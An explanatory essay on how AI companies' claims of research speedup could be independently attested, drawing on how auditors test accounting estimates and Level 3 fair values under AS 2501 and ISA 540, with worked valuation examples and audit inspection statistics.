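# Attesting AI research speedup figures: what audits of accounting estimates and Level 3 fair values can teach

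## The problem and the terms needed to follow it

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) increasingly use their own systems to do the research for the next ones, and some publish estimates of how much this helps. A speedup figure is an estimate of how many times faster AI research goes with AI help than it would without it. Nobody can measure this directly, and the same is true of many numbers in company accounts. Auditors still examine and sign those accounts, so auditing is a natural place to look for ways to check the AI companies' claims.

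In March 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, polled 130 employees across its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with a model named Mythos Preview as they would have with no AI models, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic reported the poll in its June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, adding that it expects the true gain was somewhat lower.

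The claimed speedup is output with AI divided by output without it. Anthropic can document much of the numerator, because researchers leave code and experiment logs. The denominator is a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened under a condition that did not occur. Here, it is what the same people would have produced in the same month, on the same projects, without any AI models. Suppose a researcher finished 12 experiments in March with AI. If she would have finished 3 without it, her speedup is 4, and if she would have finished 6, it is 2. The log shows 12 experiments in both cases, so checking it more carefully can't establish which speedup is correct.

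Comparing current output with output from before the tools existed does not isolate the effect of AI either. Anthropic also reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anyone with access to the records could recompute that ratio, but Anthropic's staff, computing power and projects may also have changed in those two years. Anthropic warns that lines of code measure quantity over quality and that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

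For some work, it is hard even to define how long it would have taken without AI. In April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes for one class of software errors, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. That estimate may be right, but Anthropic offers the fixes as an example of work that would not have been done without AI. The company would presumably have lived with the errors, so it is far from clear that AI saved four years of work.

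Researchers have three main ways to estimate how the work would have gone without AI. A survey asks staff to judge it, as Anthropic's poll did. Task timing compares the hours a job took with AI to an estimate of the hours a person would have needed alone. A randomized trial randomly assigns tasks to be done with or without AI, so the comparison uses real work done without AI. The trial comes closest to observing the counterfactual, but it needs people willing to work without AI, and they are getting scarce. METR (2026), a nonprofit in Berkeley that measures what AI systems can do, reported a significant increase in developers who declined to join its experiment because they did not want to work without AI.

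### Who publishes such figures, and what depends on them

Much of what AI companies publish about their research is easily mistaken for a speedup figure. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). This figure is a share of the work, and if that share consisted mostly of chores, the pace of research might hardly change.

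OpenAI released its own numbers the same month in *Research acceleration* (2026). By mid-August, its research organization was running 3.1 workdays of AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) for every workday of human labor, and the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI computation a day. OpenAI gave no overall multiple. It cautioned that progress probably won't keep pace with these measures, because the steps that are hard to automate and the supply of computing power come to limit the rest.

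Multiples do appear elsewhere. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites an estimate of at least 1.5 from Claude Opus 5.5's system card, the safety document a developer issues with a model. According to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), Anthropic invited METR to review its internal data, and in November METR estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

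The size of the speedup figure affects both Anthropic's safety duties and forecasts of AI progress. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rulebook for dangerous capabilities, ties safety duties to a doubling of the pace of progress, and Mowshowitz quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra as thinking that the company has already crossed its line for "dramatic acceleration". The full title of Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* ends with "radically shorten my timelines", meaning that the writer would expect very powerful AI much sooner. The writer doubts Anthropic's account of how productivity affects overall progress, and thinks that better evidence on the gain would be hard but possible to get.

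In *Research acceleration*, OpenAI also called for itself and other companies to be required to publicly track their progress toward recursive self-improvement, the point at which an AI system could design and develop its own successor without people. OpenAI's June 2026 policy paper, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, describes how this would work. Developers would publish reports on how they track that progress, with redactions for security and trade secrets, and share their measurements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that evaluates AI models. Outside assessors would periodically evaluate those measurements using methods developed by CAISI.

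Those methods do not exist yet. The same paper acknowledges that policymakers lack reliable ways to measure progress toward self-improvement, and asks CAISI to treat the matter as urgent. In September, OpenAI's chief of global affairs called again for shared measures in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). He also endorsed two California bills then awaiting the governor's decision. One would designate independent organizations that assess AI risks, and the other would set registration and independence rules for AI auditors. Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several outside organizations work inside the company and monitor its key metrics, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Assessors may well start work before anyone has settled what they could honestly conclude about a speedup figure whose denominator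 cannot be observed.

### Numbers in company accounts that nobody can observe

*On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, an essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, already draws the comparison with financial auditing. It imagines a law that requires companies to disclose their finances in a world without auditors. Walmart could comply by reporting its income, but the public could not tell whether the number was accurate. On this view, trust comes more from the institution that checks the disclosure than from the duty to disclose.

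That seems right, but a retailer's sales are easy to audit because tills record them and the money shows up in a bank account. The part of auditing relevant to speedup figures deals with numbers that have no such records.

A company's management prepares financial statements that set out what the company owns, what it owes and what it earned. Management can count the cash, but it has to estimate some other amounts. If the company sold washing machines in December, for example, it must enter a cost now for the repairs that customers will demand over the next two years. An amount like this, which nobody can measure directly and which depends on judgment, is called an accounting estimate. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for audits of companies listed in the United States. Its standard on accounting estimates, *AS 2501*, defines them as measurements that generally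 involve "subjective assumptions and measurement uncertainty". The resulting lack of precision is usually called estimation uncertainty. It exists even when management is honest and competent, because the facts needed to determine the number are not available.

Warranty costs eventually become known, but fair value is itself a counterfactual. It is the price an asset would fetch in an orderly sale on the measurement date, where "orderly" means that nobody forces the seller to sell in a hurry. The company usually does not intend to sell, so no such sale takes place. AS 2501 treats fair value as a form of accounting estimate.

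Accounting rules sort fair values into three levels according to the evidence behind them. A Level 1 value is the price quoted in an active market for the identical asset, such as the closing price of a listed share. A Level 2 value has no such quote but relies on other market data. For example, a company can price a rarely traded corporate bond from the yields on similar bonds that trade more often. A Level 3 value depends significantly on unobservable inputs, which are assumptions that can't be taken from market data. A stake in a private start-up usually falls into Level 3. The company must still estimate the price a buyer would pay, so it has to guess what a buyer would assume.

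A small calculation shows how much one such guess can change the result. Suppose everyone agrees that a private business will earn its owners $10 million a year indefinitely. A simple valuation divides that income by a discount rate, the yearly return a buyer would demand for taking the risk. At a rate of 10 percent the business is worth $100 million. At 8 percent it is worth $125 million, and at 12.5 percent only $80 million. No market quotes the right rate for this business, so somebody has to supply one. The speedup figure is also an agreed number divided by one that somebody had to supply.

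Under PCAOB rules, auditors should ordinarily regard an assumption as significant if it involves unobservable data, if a minor change in it can shift the estimate a lot, or if it is open to manipulation or bias. A researcher's guess at how much she would have produced without AI would qualify on all three grounds.

### What an auditor signs

At the end of an audit, an independent accountant signs an opinion on whether the financial statements, taken as a whole, present the company's position fairly in all material respects under the applicable accounting rules. The opinion does not certify each number. An auditor who signs accounts containing the $100 million business is stating that the accounts, including that figure and the company's disclosures about it, meet the rules, not that the business is worth $100 million.

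An audit is one kind of attestation, a signed conclusion by an independent party on whether someone else's statement meets stated criteria. Criteria are the definitions and rules the assessor uses to judge the statement, and in accounting they are extensive. Without criteria, the assessor can give only a personal opinion.

An attestation gives either reasonable or limited assurance. Reasonable assurance, the higher level, is what an audit gives. It means a high level of confidence, short of a guarantee, and the auditor states the conclusion positively ("the statements present fairly..."). Limited assurance takes less work, mostly questioning management and checking whether the numbers are consistent with each other. The accountant therefore gives a weaker, negative conclusion that nothing came to their attention to suggest that the statements are materially wrong. Companies often buy limited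 assurance for their quarterly accounts and reasonable assurance for their annual accounts.

Both depend on the word "material". An error is material if it is large enough that it could change a reader's decision. A $1 million error in profit would normally not change decisions about a company that earns $5 billion, but it could turn a small firm's profit into a loss. Auditors often start with a percentage of profit as the threshold, then ask whether something about the case makes a smaller error matter. A speedup figure would need the same treatment. The difference between AI making researchers 4 times and 3.9 times as productive matters little, but an error half that size could matter a great deal if a safety duty begins at a threshold between the reported figure and the true one.

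Auditors, then, routinely sign off on financial statements containing numbers that nobody can observe, including prices from sales that never happened. Perhaps an independent assessor could attest a speedup figure in the same way. The proposition has a good deal going for it. Both kinds of number combine records with a judgment about something that did not occur, and in both the people making the judgment care how it comes out. (An AI company's interest could pull either way, since a high figure advertises the product and a low one keeps it clear of safety duties.)

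Still, the comparison is imperfect. A Level 3 value usually sits among many numbers that are easier to verify, and the auditor's opinion covers all of them together, whereas a speedup figure might have to be attested by itself. Accountants also work from criteria that took decades to write. And the start-up may be sold next year, at a price that provides some evidence about the old valuation, while nobody is going to redo the research of March 2026 without AI.

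## How auditors test an estimate built on unobservable inputs

Auditors cannot observe the price in a sale that never happened, so they examine how the company reached its number and whether the evidence would support a different one. For companies listed in the United States, they follow AS 2501, whose current version replaced three older standards, including one on fair value (Center for Audit Quality, 2020). Auditors in many other countries follow International Standard on Auditing 540 (Revised), or ISA 540, which the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) issued in 2018. *Philippine Standard on Auditing 540 (Revised)* (Auditing and Assurance Standards Council [AASC], 2019) contains the full international text.

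To see how the steps fit together, suppose a listed investment fund owns all of a private software company, which has no debt and revenue of $50 million a year. Nobody has traded the company's shares for years. The fund's managers value it at 8 times revenue, or $400 million. They started from listed software companies that trade at about 10 times revenue, then took off 20 percent because a private company is harder to resell. The fund's auditor has set materiality at $10 million.

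The revenue comes from records, and the multiple of 8 is the unobservable input. Changing the multiple by 1 changes the value by $50 million, so a change of 0.2 moves it by the full $10 million. No amount of research on comparable companies will let the auditor determine whether the right multiple is 7.8 or 8.

### Assessing the risk

The auditor first works out how the estimate could go wrong. Under ISA 540, the auditor considers estimation uncertainty, complexity and subjectivity in particular. Complexity is the difficulty of the method or the data, as in a model with hundreds of linked inputs. Subjectivity is the discretion managers have when neither the accounting rules nor the facts settle the answer.

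The software company's value is highly uncertain and subjective, but it isn't complex, because the calculation is just 50 times 8. The auditor's tests have to fit the reasons for the risk, so rechecking the arithmetic would achieve very little, and the time is better spent on the choice of listed companies and the 20 percent discount.

ISA 540 also lists warning signs, including a method that is not established in the industry and a model that managers built themselves with little experience of such work. Both would probably apply to any speedup figure an AI company published today.

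Auditors following international standards must separately assess how likely the company's own controls are to miss an error. For instance, a fund might have a valuation committee that questions the managers' numbers. The auditor can rely on that committee only after testing whether it works. A committee can only partly check a number that depends mainly on judgment, so the auditor may do better to concentrate on testing the number itself.

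In the United States, most of the rules on assessing risk are in a companion standard, AS 2110. But AS 2501 adds that when the parts of an estimate carry very different risks, the auditor's work must address those differences. Here, checking the revenue thoroughly would not reduce the risk in the multiple.

Auditors also compare past estimates with what happened later. Suppose the fund sold another private company last spring for $90 million, having valued it at $130 million a few months earlier. ISA 540 requires the auditor to review outcomes like this when assessing the current year's risks, and American auditors do a similar review under their fraud standard. The old valuation may have been sensible given what the managers knew at the time, and the review isn't meant to second-guess it. Still, a $40 million shortfall is a good reason to examine the software company's valuation more closely.

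### Choosing an approach

The PCAOB and the IAASB give auditors the same three approaches:

- **Testing the company's process.** The auditor examines the method, data and assumptions that produced the company's number.
- **Developing an independent estimate.** The auditor works out a value or a range and compares the company's number with it.
- **Using later events.** The auditor looks at what happened after the measurement date, such as a sale of the asset.

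The auditor can combine these approaches or use a different one for each assumption. Testing the company's process makes sense if its past estimates have held up well, or if the accounting rules spell out how to make the estimate. An independent estimate is more attractive if past estimates turned out badly, the company's controls are weak, or good alternative data exist. The fund's $40 million shortfall is a reason to prefer an independent estimate.

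Auditors can test some estimates almost entirely against later events. If a company sells its entire stock of a discontinued product in January, the auditor has excellent evidence of what the stock was worth in December. Fair values are harder to test this way, because a later price may reflect later conditions.

Suppose a buyer paid $350 million for the software company in February. If nothing important had changed since December, $400 million was almost certainly too high. But if the company had lost its largest customer in January, $400 million might still have been right at year end. The auditor has to take such changes into account, which become more likely as time passes.

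The international rule covers events up to the date of the auditor's report. AS 2501 gives no end date for this test, though an auditor can't base an opinion on events that happen after signing it. No sale takes place in this example, so the auditor tests the managers' process and develops an independent range for the multiple.

### Testing the method and the data

The auditor asks whether the accounting rules permit the method and whether it suits the asset. A multiple of revenue is a common way to value a growing software company that makes little profit, but it would be unsuitable for a warehouse. If the managers have changed their method since last year, the auditor needs to know why.

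AS 2501 also covers cases where managers tried several methods and got very different answers. Suppose they also valued the software company by forecasting its future cash flows and got only $340 million, which is $60 million less than the multiple gave. They may have had a good reason to prefer the multiple, but the auditor has to find out what it was and judge whether the choice was appropriate, because a gap that large gives managers a lot of room to pick the answer they like.

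For more complex models, auditors may look at how the company checked the model before using it. The guidance in ISA 540 suggests considering whether the company tested the model's theory and mathematics, checked its inputs, and compared its output with actual transactions. For assets that are rarely sold, the comparison with transactions is the hardest of these checks.

The auditor must then test the data, either by checking whether the $50 million of revenue is accurate and complete or by testing the controls meant to make it so. The auditor could, for example, compare a sample of sales with contracts and bank receipts. If $2 million of the revenue came from a one-off contract, and buyers would ignore that revenue, the valuation is $16 million too high at the managers' multiple.

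Data can be accurate but unsuitable for the estimate. If the listed companies' multiples are based on next year's expected revenue, applying them to the software company's revenue from last year would be a mistake. The PCAOB requires auditors to check that data is relevant to what the company is trying to measure, that the company uses it consistently elsewhere in the accounts, and that any change of source is appropriate.

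### Testing the significant assumptions

The auditor next identifies the assumptions that most affect the result. PCAOB inspectors still find audits that miss some of them, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *PCAOB’s Latest ‘Audit Focus’ Explores Challenges of Auditing Accounting Estimates* (2025). In the example, the significant assumptions are the listed companies' multiple of 10 and the 20 percent discount.

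Under AS 2501, the company needs a reasonable basis for each significant assumption, including when it chooses from a range of possible assumptions. Each one must also be consistent with several kinds of external and internal evidence, where they apply. The table uses invented facts about the software company to show what each test might reveal.

| What the auditor examines | What it could reveal about the multiple of 8 |
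|---|---|
| The company's basis for the assumption | The managers cannot explain why they left out two cheaper listed companies |
| Industry, regulatory and economic conditions | Software prices have fallen since last year, but the managers kept the same multiple |
| The company's objectives, strategies and business risks | The multiple implies rapid growth, but the software company plans to halve its sales team |
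| Existing market information | Two of the listed companies are growing twice as fast as the software company |
| Historical or recent experience | The fund recently sold a similar business for much less than its recorded value |
| Assumptions in the company's other estimates | The fund values another, very similar software company at 6 times revenue |

The auditor has to evaluate the assumptions together as well as separately. A multiple of 10 for the listed companies and a 20 percent discount might each be defensible alone. But if both are at the optimistic end of what the evidence allows, together they may give a value that few buyers would pay.

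AS 2501 also requires auditors to understand how management analyzed the effect of other reasonably likely assumptions on critical accounting estimates, broadly those that are both highly uncertain and important to the company's results. A fund manager who has never calculated a company's value at another plausible multiple, such as 7 times revenue, has given little thought to how uncertain the estimate is.

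When an estimate depends on what the company plans to do, the auditor considers whether the company has carried out its past plans, what its budgets and minutes show, and whether it has the money and legal freedom to go ahead. Fair value depends instead on what buyers in the market would assume. If the fund's managers justify a high multiple by planning to merge the software company with another of their businesses, the plan supports that multiple only if other buyers would expect similar gains.

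### The additional rule for unobservable inputs

Paragraph A10 of AS 2501 adds a rule for financial instruments whose value depends significantly on unobservable inputs, such as the fund's shares in the software company. The auditor must understand how the audited company determined those inputs, then consider two matters in judging whether they are reasonable.

Auditors evaluate whether a company's adjustments to observable information generally reflect what market participants would assume, including about risk. Suppose managers value a private software company by starting from the observable prices of similar listed companies and applying a 20 percent discount. The discount is their adjustment, and their sincere belief in it doesn't matter if buyers would insist on a larger one. If the auditor's valuation specialist studies recent sales of private software companies and finds that buyers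 paid about 25 percent less than the prices of similar listed companies implied, the managers would need a convincing reason for using a smaller discount.

The auditor also evaluates how the company reached its fair value overall, including whether it properly considered the information available. If the fund turned down an offer of $330 million for the software company in September and left that offer out of its valuation, the auditor would want to know why. There may be an innocent explanation, such as unusual conditions attached to the offer.

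A fair value estimate must use the assumptions that market participants would make, which gives the auditor an outside standard for judging a number that nobody can observe. The auditor can gather evidence of those assumptions from sales of similar companies. Nobody buys or sells a month of research done without AI, so a speedup figure will need some other standard.

### Relying on someone else's price

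Many companies get prices from outside firms, which seems like an easy way to avoid bias. It can help, but auditors still have to decide how much an outside price is worth as evidence. For a pricing service, a firm that regularly supplies subscribers with prices for things like bonds, the PCAOB lists three factors that affect reliability:

- how much experience and expertise the service has with that type of asset, including whether it prices such assets routinely
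- whether its method follows the applicable accounting rules
- whether the company's management can control or significantly influence it

Subscribers can often challenge a price they think is wrong, but such a procedure does not by itself mean that management controls the service.

A reliable pricing service can still supply a price that is weak evidence, especially if nothing similar has traded recently. The auditor then has to do more work, including evaluating the inputs the service used. When several services supply prices, AS 2501 lets auditors ask for less detail about their methods only if there are recent trades in the same or very similar assets, several services routinely price that type of asset, their prices are reasonably consistent, and their inputs are generally observable. These conditions seem sensible, since services can easily agree because they all made the same guess.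 Level 3 values will usually fail at least one of the conditions.

No service routinely prices the software company, so the fund might hire a valuation firm to value it. Auditors treat the firm as the fund's specialist and examine its competence and objectivity along with its work. Under ISA 540, the firm's assumptions become management's own once management uses them, so the fund's managers can't defend a multiple of 8 just by saying the firm chose it.

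### Building a range and measuring the error

The auditor can now estimate the value independently. An auditor may use the company's method or data, but only after testing them. In the example, the auditor accepts the $50 million of revenue and the use of a multiple, but replaces the managers' assumptions.

The typical multiple lies between 8 and 10, depending on which listed companies are treated as comparable. The auditor's specialist supports a discount of 25 percent. That gives 6 to 7.5 times revenue, or $300 million to $375 million.

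The auditor may not widen this range just to be safe. AS 2501 requires that the range include only reasonable outcomes and that sufficient evidence support it, and ISA 540 has a very similar rule. Suppose one fast-growing listed company trades at 12 times revenue. Accepting it as a comparable would raise the top of the range to $450 million, and the managers' $400 million would then fall well inside. The auditor can accept the company only if the evidence shows that it is comparable.

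According to the guidance in the AASC text, an auditor will probably test the two ends of a range of $300 million to $375 million, and if both are reasonable, the values between them are too. The auditor is not expected to obtain separate evidence for every value in the range.

The managers' $400 million is above the range, so it contains a misstatement. Under *AS 2810*, the PCAOB's standard on evaluating audit results, auditors measure the misstatement from the closest reasonable estimate, which here is $375 million, so the misstatement is $25 million. They don't use the $62.5 million difference from the midpoint of $337.5 million, because they have already accepted $375 million as reasonable. Auditors following the international guidance measure the misstatement the same way.

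The $25 million difference is two and a half times materiality, so the auditor can't give the fund a clean opinion unless the managers correct it. Lowering the value to $375 million would be enough, even though that is the top of the range.

The auditor accepts any value in a range $75 million wide, 7.5 times materiality, even though a $10 million error could change an investor's decision. The IAASB recognizes in its guidance that a range can be several times materiality when the uncertainty is that large, as often happens in banking and insurance. A wide range should still make the auditor reconsider whether there is enough evidence for the values within it, and it makes the company's disclosures about uncertainty more important. AS 2501 has no comparable passage about the width of a range.

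US and international standards also differ when an auditor arrives at a single number. If the evidence best supports $350 million and the company has recorded $370 million, the $20 million difference ordinarily isn't a misstatement in the United States, as long as $370 million is reasonable and follows the accounting rules. The guidance in ISA 540 is stricter on its face, because it treats the difference as a misstatement when the evidence supports a point estimate of $350 million. If the evidence instead supports a range that includes $370 million, an international auditor wouldn't have to treat the difference as a misstatement. So the result can depend on whether the auditor thinks the evidence is precise enough to support one number.

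### Judging management bias

If the managers had originally recorded $370 million, their estimate would have passed the range test. But that figure is $32.5 million above the midpoint and close to the highest value the auditor would accept. One such estimate doesn't prove much, because the managers may have read the evidence differently from the auditor.

A pattern across valuations is stronger evidence of bias than a single valuation. Suppose the fund owns ten private companies, and the managers value each one $30 million above the figure that the evidence best supports. Each valuation might be reasonable by itself, but together they add $300 million to the fund's reported assets. AS 2810 requires auditors to consider whether differences that all push earnings in the same direction indicate bias. Auditors must also watch for estimates that cluster at one end of the range one year and at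 the other end the next, since managers could be using these swings to smooth earnings across good and bad years.

ISA 540 includes a similar warning about the assumptions inside a single estimate. If management has worked out an appropriate range for each of several assumptions and always picks the most favorable end, that may be an indicator of bias. Managers may also show bias if they correct errors that made their results look worse but resist correcting those that made them look better.

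Under ISA 540, signs of management bias may mean that the auditor should reassess the risks or get more evidence, but they do not themselves count as misstatements when the auditor judges an individual estimate. Bias is fraud if management intends to mislead. American auditors who identify bias must consider whether its effect, together with any uncorrected misstatements, makes the accounts materially wrong.

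An auditor can compare ten valuations within one fund and follow them for years. An assessor of speedup figures may have only one or two numbers a year from each AI company, so bias toward the result the company wants will be harder to spot.

### Checking what the company discloses

A reader who sees only "$375 million" in the accounts cannot tell that $300 million was also reasonable. Accounting rules therefore require companies to disclose more about Level 3 values than about the other levels, and the auditor has to check those disclosures.

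In the United States, the fair value rules are in Topic 820 of the accounting code. For Level 3 values that appear in the accounts every period, a listed company must describe its valuation technique and inputs, and give figures for the significant unobservable inputs, including their range and weighted average. It must also show how the total changed over the year, with gains and losses listed separately from purchases, sales and transfers between levels. If different unobservable inputs could have made the value significantly higher or lower, the company must explain that uncertainty in words.

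Companies that use international accounting rules follow IFRS 13, which has similar requirements. It also requires a company to disclose when reasonably possible alternative inputs would significantly change the value of its financial assets or liabilities, and to quantify the effect.

The fund shows why this matters. After the correction, it reports the software company at $375 million, using a multiple of 7.5. Under the American rules, the notes could give that multiple and explain that a lower one would reduce the value. A reader who doesn't know the software company's revenue couldn't work out by how much. Under the international rules, if a multiple of 6 is a reasonably possible alternative, the notes would have to include the $75 million drop to $300 million. (American securities rules do ask many listed companies for figures on the sensitivity of their critical estimates, where these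 are material and reasonably available, but in management's commentary and not in the accounts themselves.)

The international auditing standard also covers management's handling of uncertainty in more detail than AS 2501. The auditor must examine whether management took appropriate steps to understand the uncertainty, choose a suitable estimate and disclose the uncertainty. If not, the auditor asks management to do more, for example by trying other assumptions. If the response is inadequate, the auditor must develop an independent estimate or range where practicable. AS 2501 has no such sequence, although American auditors must also evaluate whether the accounts include the information needed for a fair presentation.

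A company can meet every specific disclosure rule and still give readers the wrong impression. An auditor following international standards may then conclude that the accounts are materially misstated without additional disclosures.

ISA 540 recognizes that uncertainty can be too high for any reasonable estimate, and that accounting rules may then keep an item out of the accounts or prohibit measuring it at fair value. The company may have to describe the uncertainty in the notes instead. If the auditor can't get enough evidence to judge the accounts as a whole, AS 2810 points to a qualified opinion, which makes an exception for the part in doubt, or a disclaimer, in which the auditor gives no opinion.

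### Recent changes and reviews

The IAASB is reviewing ISA 540. In February it opened a public survey on whether the standard has achieved its purpose and what problems auditors have had with it (IAASB, 2026). The survey closed in June, and the review was on the agenda for the board's September meeting (IAASB, 2026). The IAASB's *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) set the last quarter of 2026 as the target for recommendations.

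Responses so far suggest that people approve of the standard but find it hard to apply. The International Forum of Independent Audit Regulators credited it with making key areas clearer but told the board that significant practical challenges remain, according to the Swiss audit regulator's summary, *IFIAR issues a statement* (RAB-ASR, 2026). The accounting body CPA Australia said in its *ISA 540 (Revised) Post-Implementation Survey* (2026) that the standard had largely achieved its purpose, but that auditors of complex estimates can find it difficult to challenge sophisticated models without relying too much on management or experts.

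Related standards may change sooner than ISA 540. In June, the IAASB (2026) approved draft revisions to its standards on audit evidence, responses to risk and analytical procedures. ISA 540 relies heavily on the first two. Comments close on December 15, 2026, according to The Accountant. The board's work plan schedules the final versions for late 2027.

In the United States, the PCAOB staff's May 2025 *Audit Focus* reminded auditors of the existing requirements. AS 2501 now refers auditors to a new paragraph in the PCAOB's evidence standard. That paragraph covers electronic information that a company received from outside sources, and it applies to fiscal years beginning on or after December 15, 2025. The three approaches and the tests for significant assumptions remain in place.

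In its response, CPA Australia asked for more guidance on "black box" models, whose logic the auditor cannot fully see. It is unclear how much evidence an auditor would need for an estimate from such a model, or how to document it. An assessor could face the same problem if an AI company used its own AI models to estimate how long its research would have taken without them.

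## How well audits of Level 3 values have worked

The evidence on how well these audits work is indirect, because nobody can observe the true values to compare with the audited ones. Regulators' inspectors review audit files and judge whether the auditor had enough support for the opinion. Researchers compare the values that different companies gave the same asset, or interview people who worked on the audits. Occasionally a valuation turns out so badly that a regulator reconstructs how it got into the accounts. Most of this evidence covers accounting estimates or fair values in general, and little of it isolates Level 3.

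### What inspectors find

The PCAOB adopted the current AS 2501 in December 2018, after its inspectors had seen auditors make the same kinds of mistakes for years. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator that must approve PCAOB standards, published the Board's reasons in *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board; Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules* (2019). Some auditors had not tested enough of the company data behind an estimate. Others had not evaluated whether management's significant assumptions were reasonable, or had not understood the information they got from outside pricing sources. The Board often attributed these failures to a lack of professional skepticism, the questioning attitude auditors are supposed to bring to what management tells them.

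The Board also reported some signs that the problems were becoming less common, though not at every firm. Two commenters questioned whether deficient audits were a reason to rewrite the standards, which is a fair question because an auditor who ignores one rule may well ignore its replacement. The Board answered that a pattern of deficiencies lasting for years raised doubts about auditors' skepticism and the quality of their audits, and that more specific directions should make the work more consistent.

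The most detailed recent figures are in the *Survey of Inspection Findings 2025* (2026) from the International Forum of Independent Audit Regulators (IFIAR), whose members inspect audits in their own countries. The survey covers firms in the six largest global audit networks. Regulators inspected 836 audits of listed companies and similar entities, and 292 of them had at least one finding, which IFIAR defines as a significant deficiency in meeting auditing standards. Estimates had the highest rate of findings among the survey's 17 topics.

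| Survey year | Inspected audits with any finding | Audits in which regulators examined estimates | Of those, audits with a finding on estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 30% | 573 | 107 (19%) |
| 2022 | 26% | 562 | 97 (17%) |
| 2023 | 32% | 538 | 98 (18%) |
| 2024 | 34% | 472 | 77 (16%) |
| 2025 | 35% | 498 | 112 (22%) |

The 112 audits in the last row produced 166 findings on estimates. In 95 of them, the auditor had failed to assess whether the assumptions were reasonable, including by weighing contrary evidence. Another 31 concerned inaccurate or untested data, and 25 concerned the auditor's assessment of risk. So the most common failure was in the step that matters most for a Level 3 value. Only 10 concerned signs of bias. Auditors may be better at spotting bias than at testing assumptions, or inspectors may find it harder to prove that an auditor missed bias than that an auditor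 skipped a test.

Audits of the most important banks and insurers, which tend to hold many hard-to-value assets, did worse. Regulators reported findings in 18 of 39, although IFIAR cautions against drawing strong conclusions from so small a group.

These rates do not show how often audits in general are deficient. Many regulators pick audits they consider risky, and the mix of firms and countries changes every year. The figures also lag, since about 91 percent of results concern accounts for 2023 or 2024. IFIAR warns that a change from one year to the next doesn't necessarily mean audits got better or worse, but still calls the current rate concerning.

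In the United States, by contrast, the PCAOB has reported a falling share of inspected audits in which the firm lacked sufficient appropriate evidence for its opinion when it signed. The share was 46 percent in 2023 and 39 percent in 2024, according to the PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025). It then fell to 23 percent in 2025, from a revised 38 percent the year before. At the Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC), it fell from 20 percent to 8 percent. Jha's *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025* (2026) gives the breakdown by type of firm.

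CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) puts the odds that chance alone explains the Big Four's steep improvement at 1 in 14,000. Earlier trends would have led to a rate of 14 to 17 percent. The post suggests that the regulator may have become more lenient, since the SEC had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget. Firms can also contest draft findings in private before the reports come out. The post calls this explanation speculative.

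In Jha's breakdown, the rate at the smaller American firms that are inspected annually and don't belong to the global networks fell from 52 percent to 18 percent, a larger drop than would be expected if the PCAOB had gone easy only on the Big Four. The rate at the networks' foreign member firms rose from 24 percent to 26 percent, when it should have fallen if the PCAOB had gone easy on everyone. Some of the improvement is probably real. The PCAOB's chairman says the organization is still working out what caused it.

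Even if the 8 percent figure were perfectly reliable, it would be little evidence of how well auditors test Level 3 values. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) reports that inspectors reviewed revenue most often at each of the Big Four. Inventory came next at EY and KPMG. At BDO and Grant Thornton, the two smallest of the six largest firms, about a third of inspected audits were deficient, and problems with testing an estimate were among the most common at both.

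### Uncertainty many times larger than materiality

An estimate can remain very uncertain even after an auditor has done everything the standard requires. Christensen, Glover and Wood (2012) examined public companies' reported estimates and found that those based on management's own models and inputs could have a range of uncertainty many times larger than materiality. Changes in such estimates often go into profit, so the uncertainty also affects figures like earnings per share.

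The uncertainty in Level 3 values can be many times an auditor's materiality threshold. Suppose a bank earns $100 million a year and its auditor sets materiality at 5 percent of profit, or $5 million. The bank also holds $2 billion of Level 3 assets, whose value could be up to 3 percent higher or lower under other reasonable inputs. That is $60 million in either direction, or 12 times materiality. If the whole difference went through this year's profit, the bank could have reported anything from $40 million to $160 million with equally good support.

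Christensen and colleagues argue that regulators and standard setters may now expect more assurance on the most uncertain estimates than auditors can give. They do not dispute that audits and fair values are useful.

Some commenters made a version of this complaint while the PCAOB was writing AS 2501. They argued that extra audit work would not improve financial reporting, because the estimates would remain just as uncertain. The Board replied in the SEC notice that neither it nor auditors are responsible for limiting the uncertainty. The uncertainty comes from what the accounting rules require companies to measure, from the economic conditions behind the estimate, and from the need to judge future outcomes. The auditor must decide whether the estimate is reasonable and follows those rules, and whether management's bias has affected the accounts.

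This is a good answer to the claim that the extra work is pointless. An auditor who finds that management ignored two cheaper comparable companies has learned something useful, even if the remaining range is wide. But even on this argument, a clean opinion can accompany a number that might easily have been quite different, and that should worry a reader.

A related argument is that inspectors ask for more certainty than estimates allow, so that some of their findings are really disagreements about how much evidence is enough. There is some support for it. Hogan, Stein and Stuber (2020), in *Auditing the Fair Values of Investment Securities*, summarize field research by Cannon and Bedard (2017) and by Glover, Taylor and Wu (2019) on why auditors struggle with fair values. One reason is that auditors and regulators interpret the standards differently. The others are more practical:

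- The assumptions are highly subjective.
- Outside firms can't or won't explain the data in their models.
- Some managers don't understand their own valuations well enough.
- Auditors lack concise guidance.

If a pricing firm refuses to disclose its model, an auditor may do everything possible and still have little evidence. An inspector could reasonably call that evidence insufficient, though the auditor could fairly object that no more was available.

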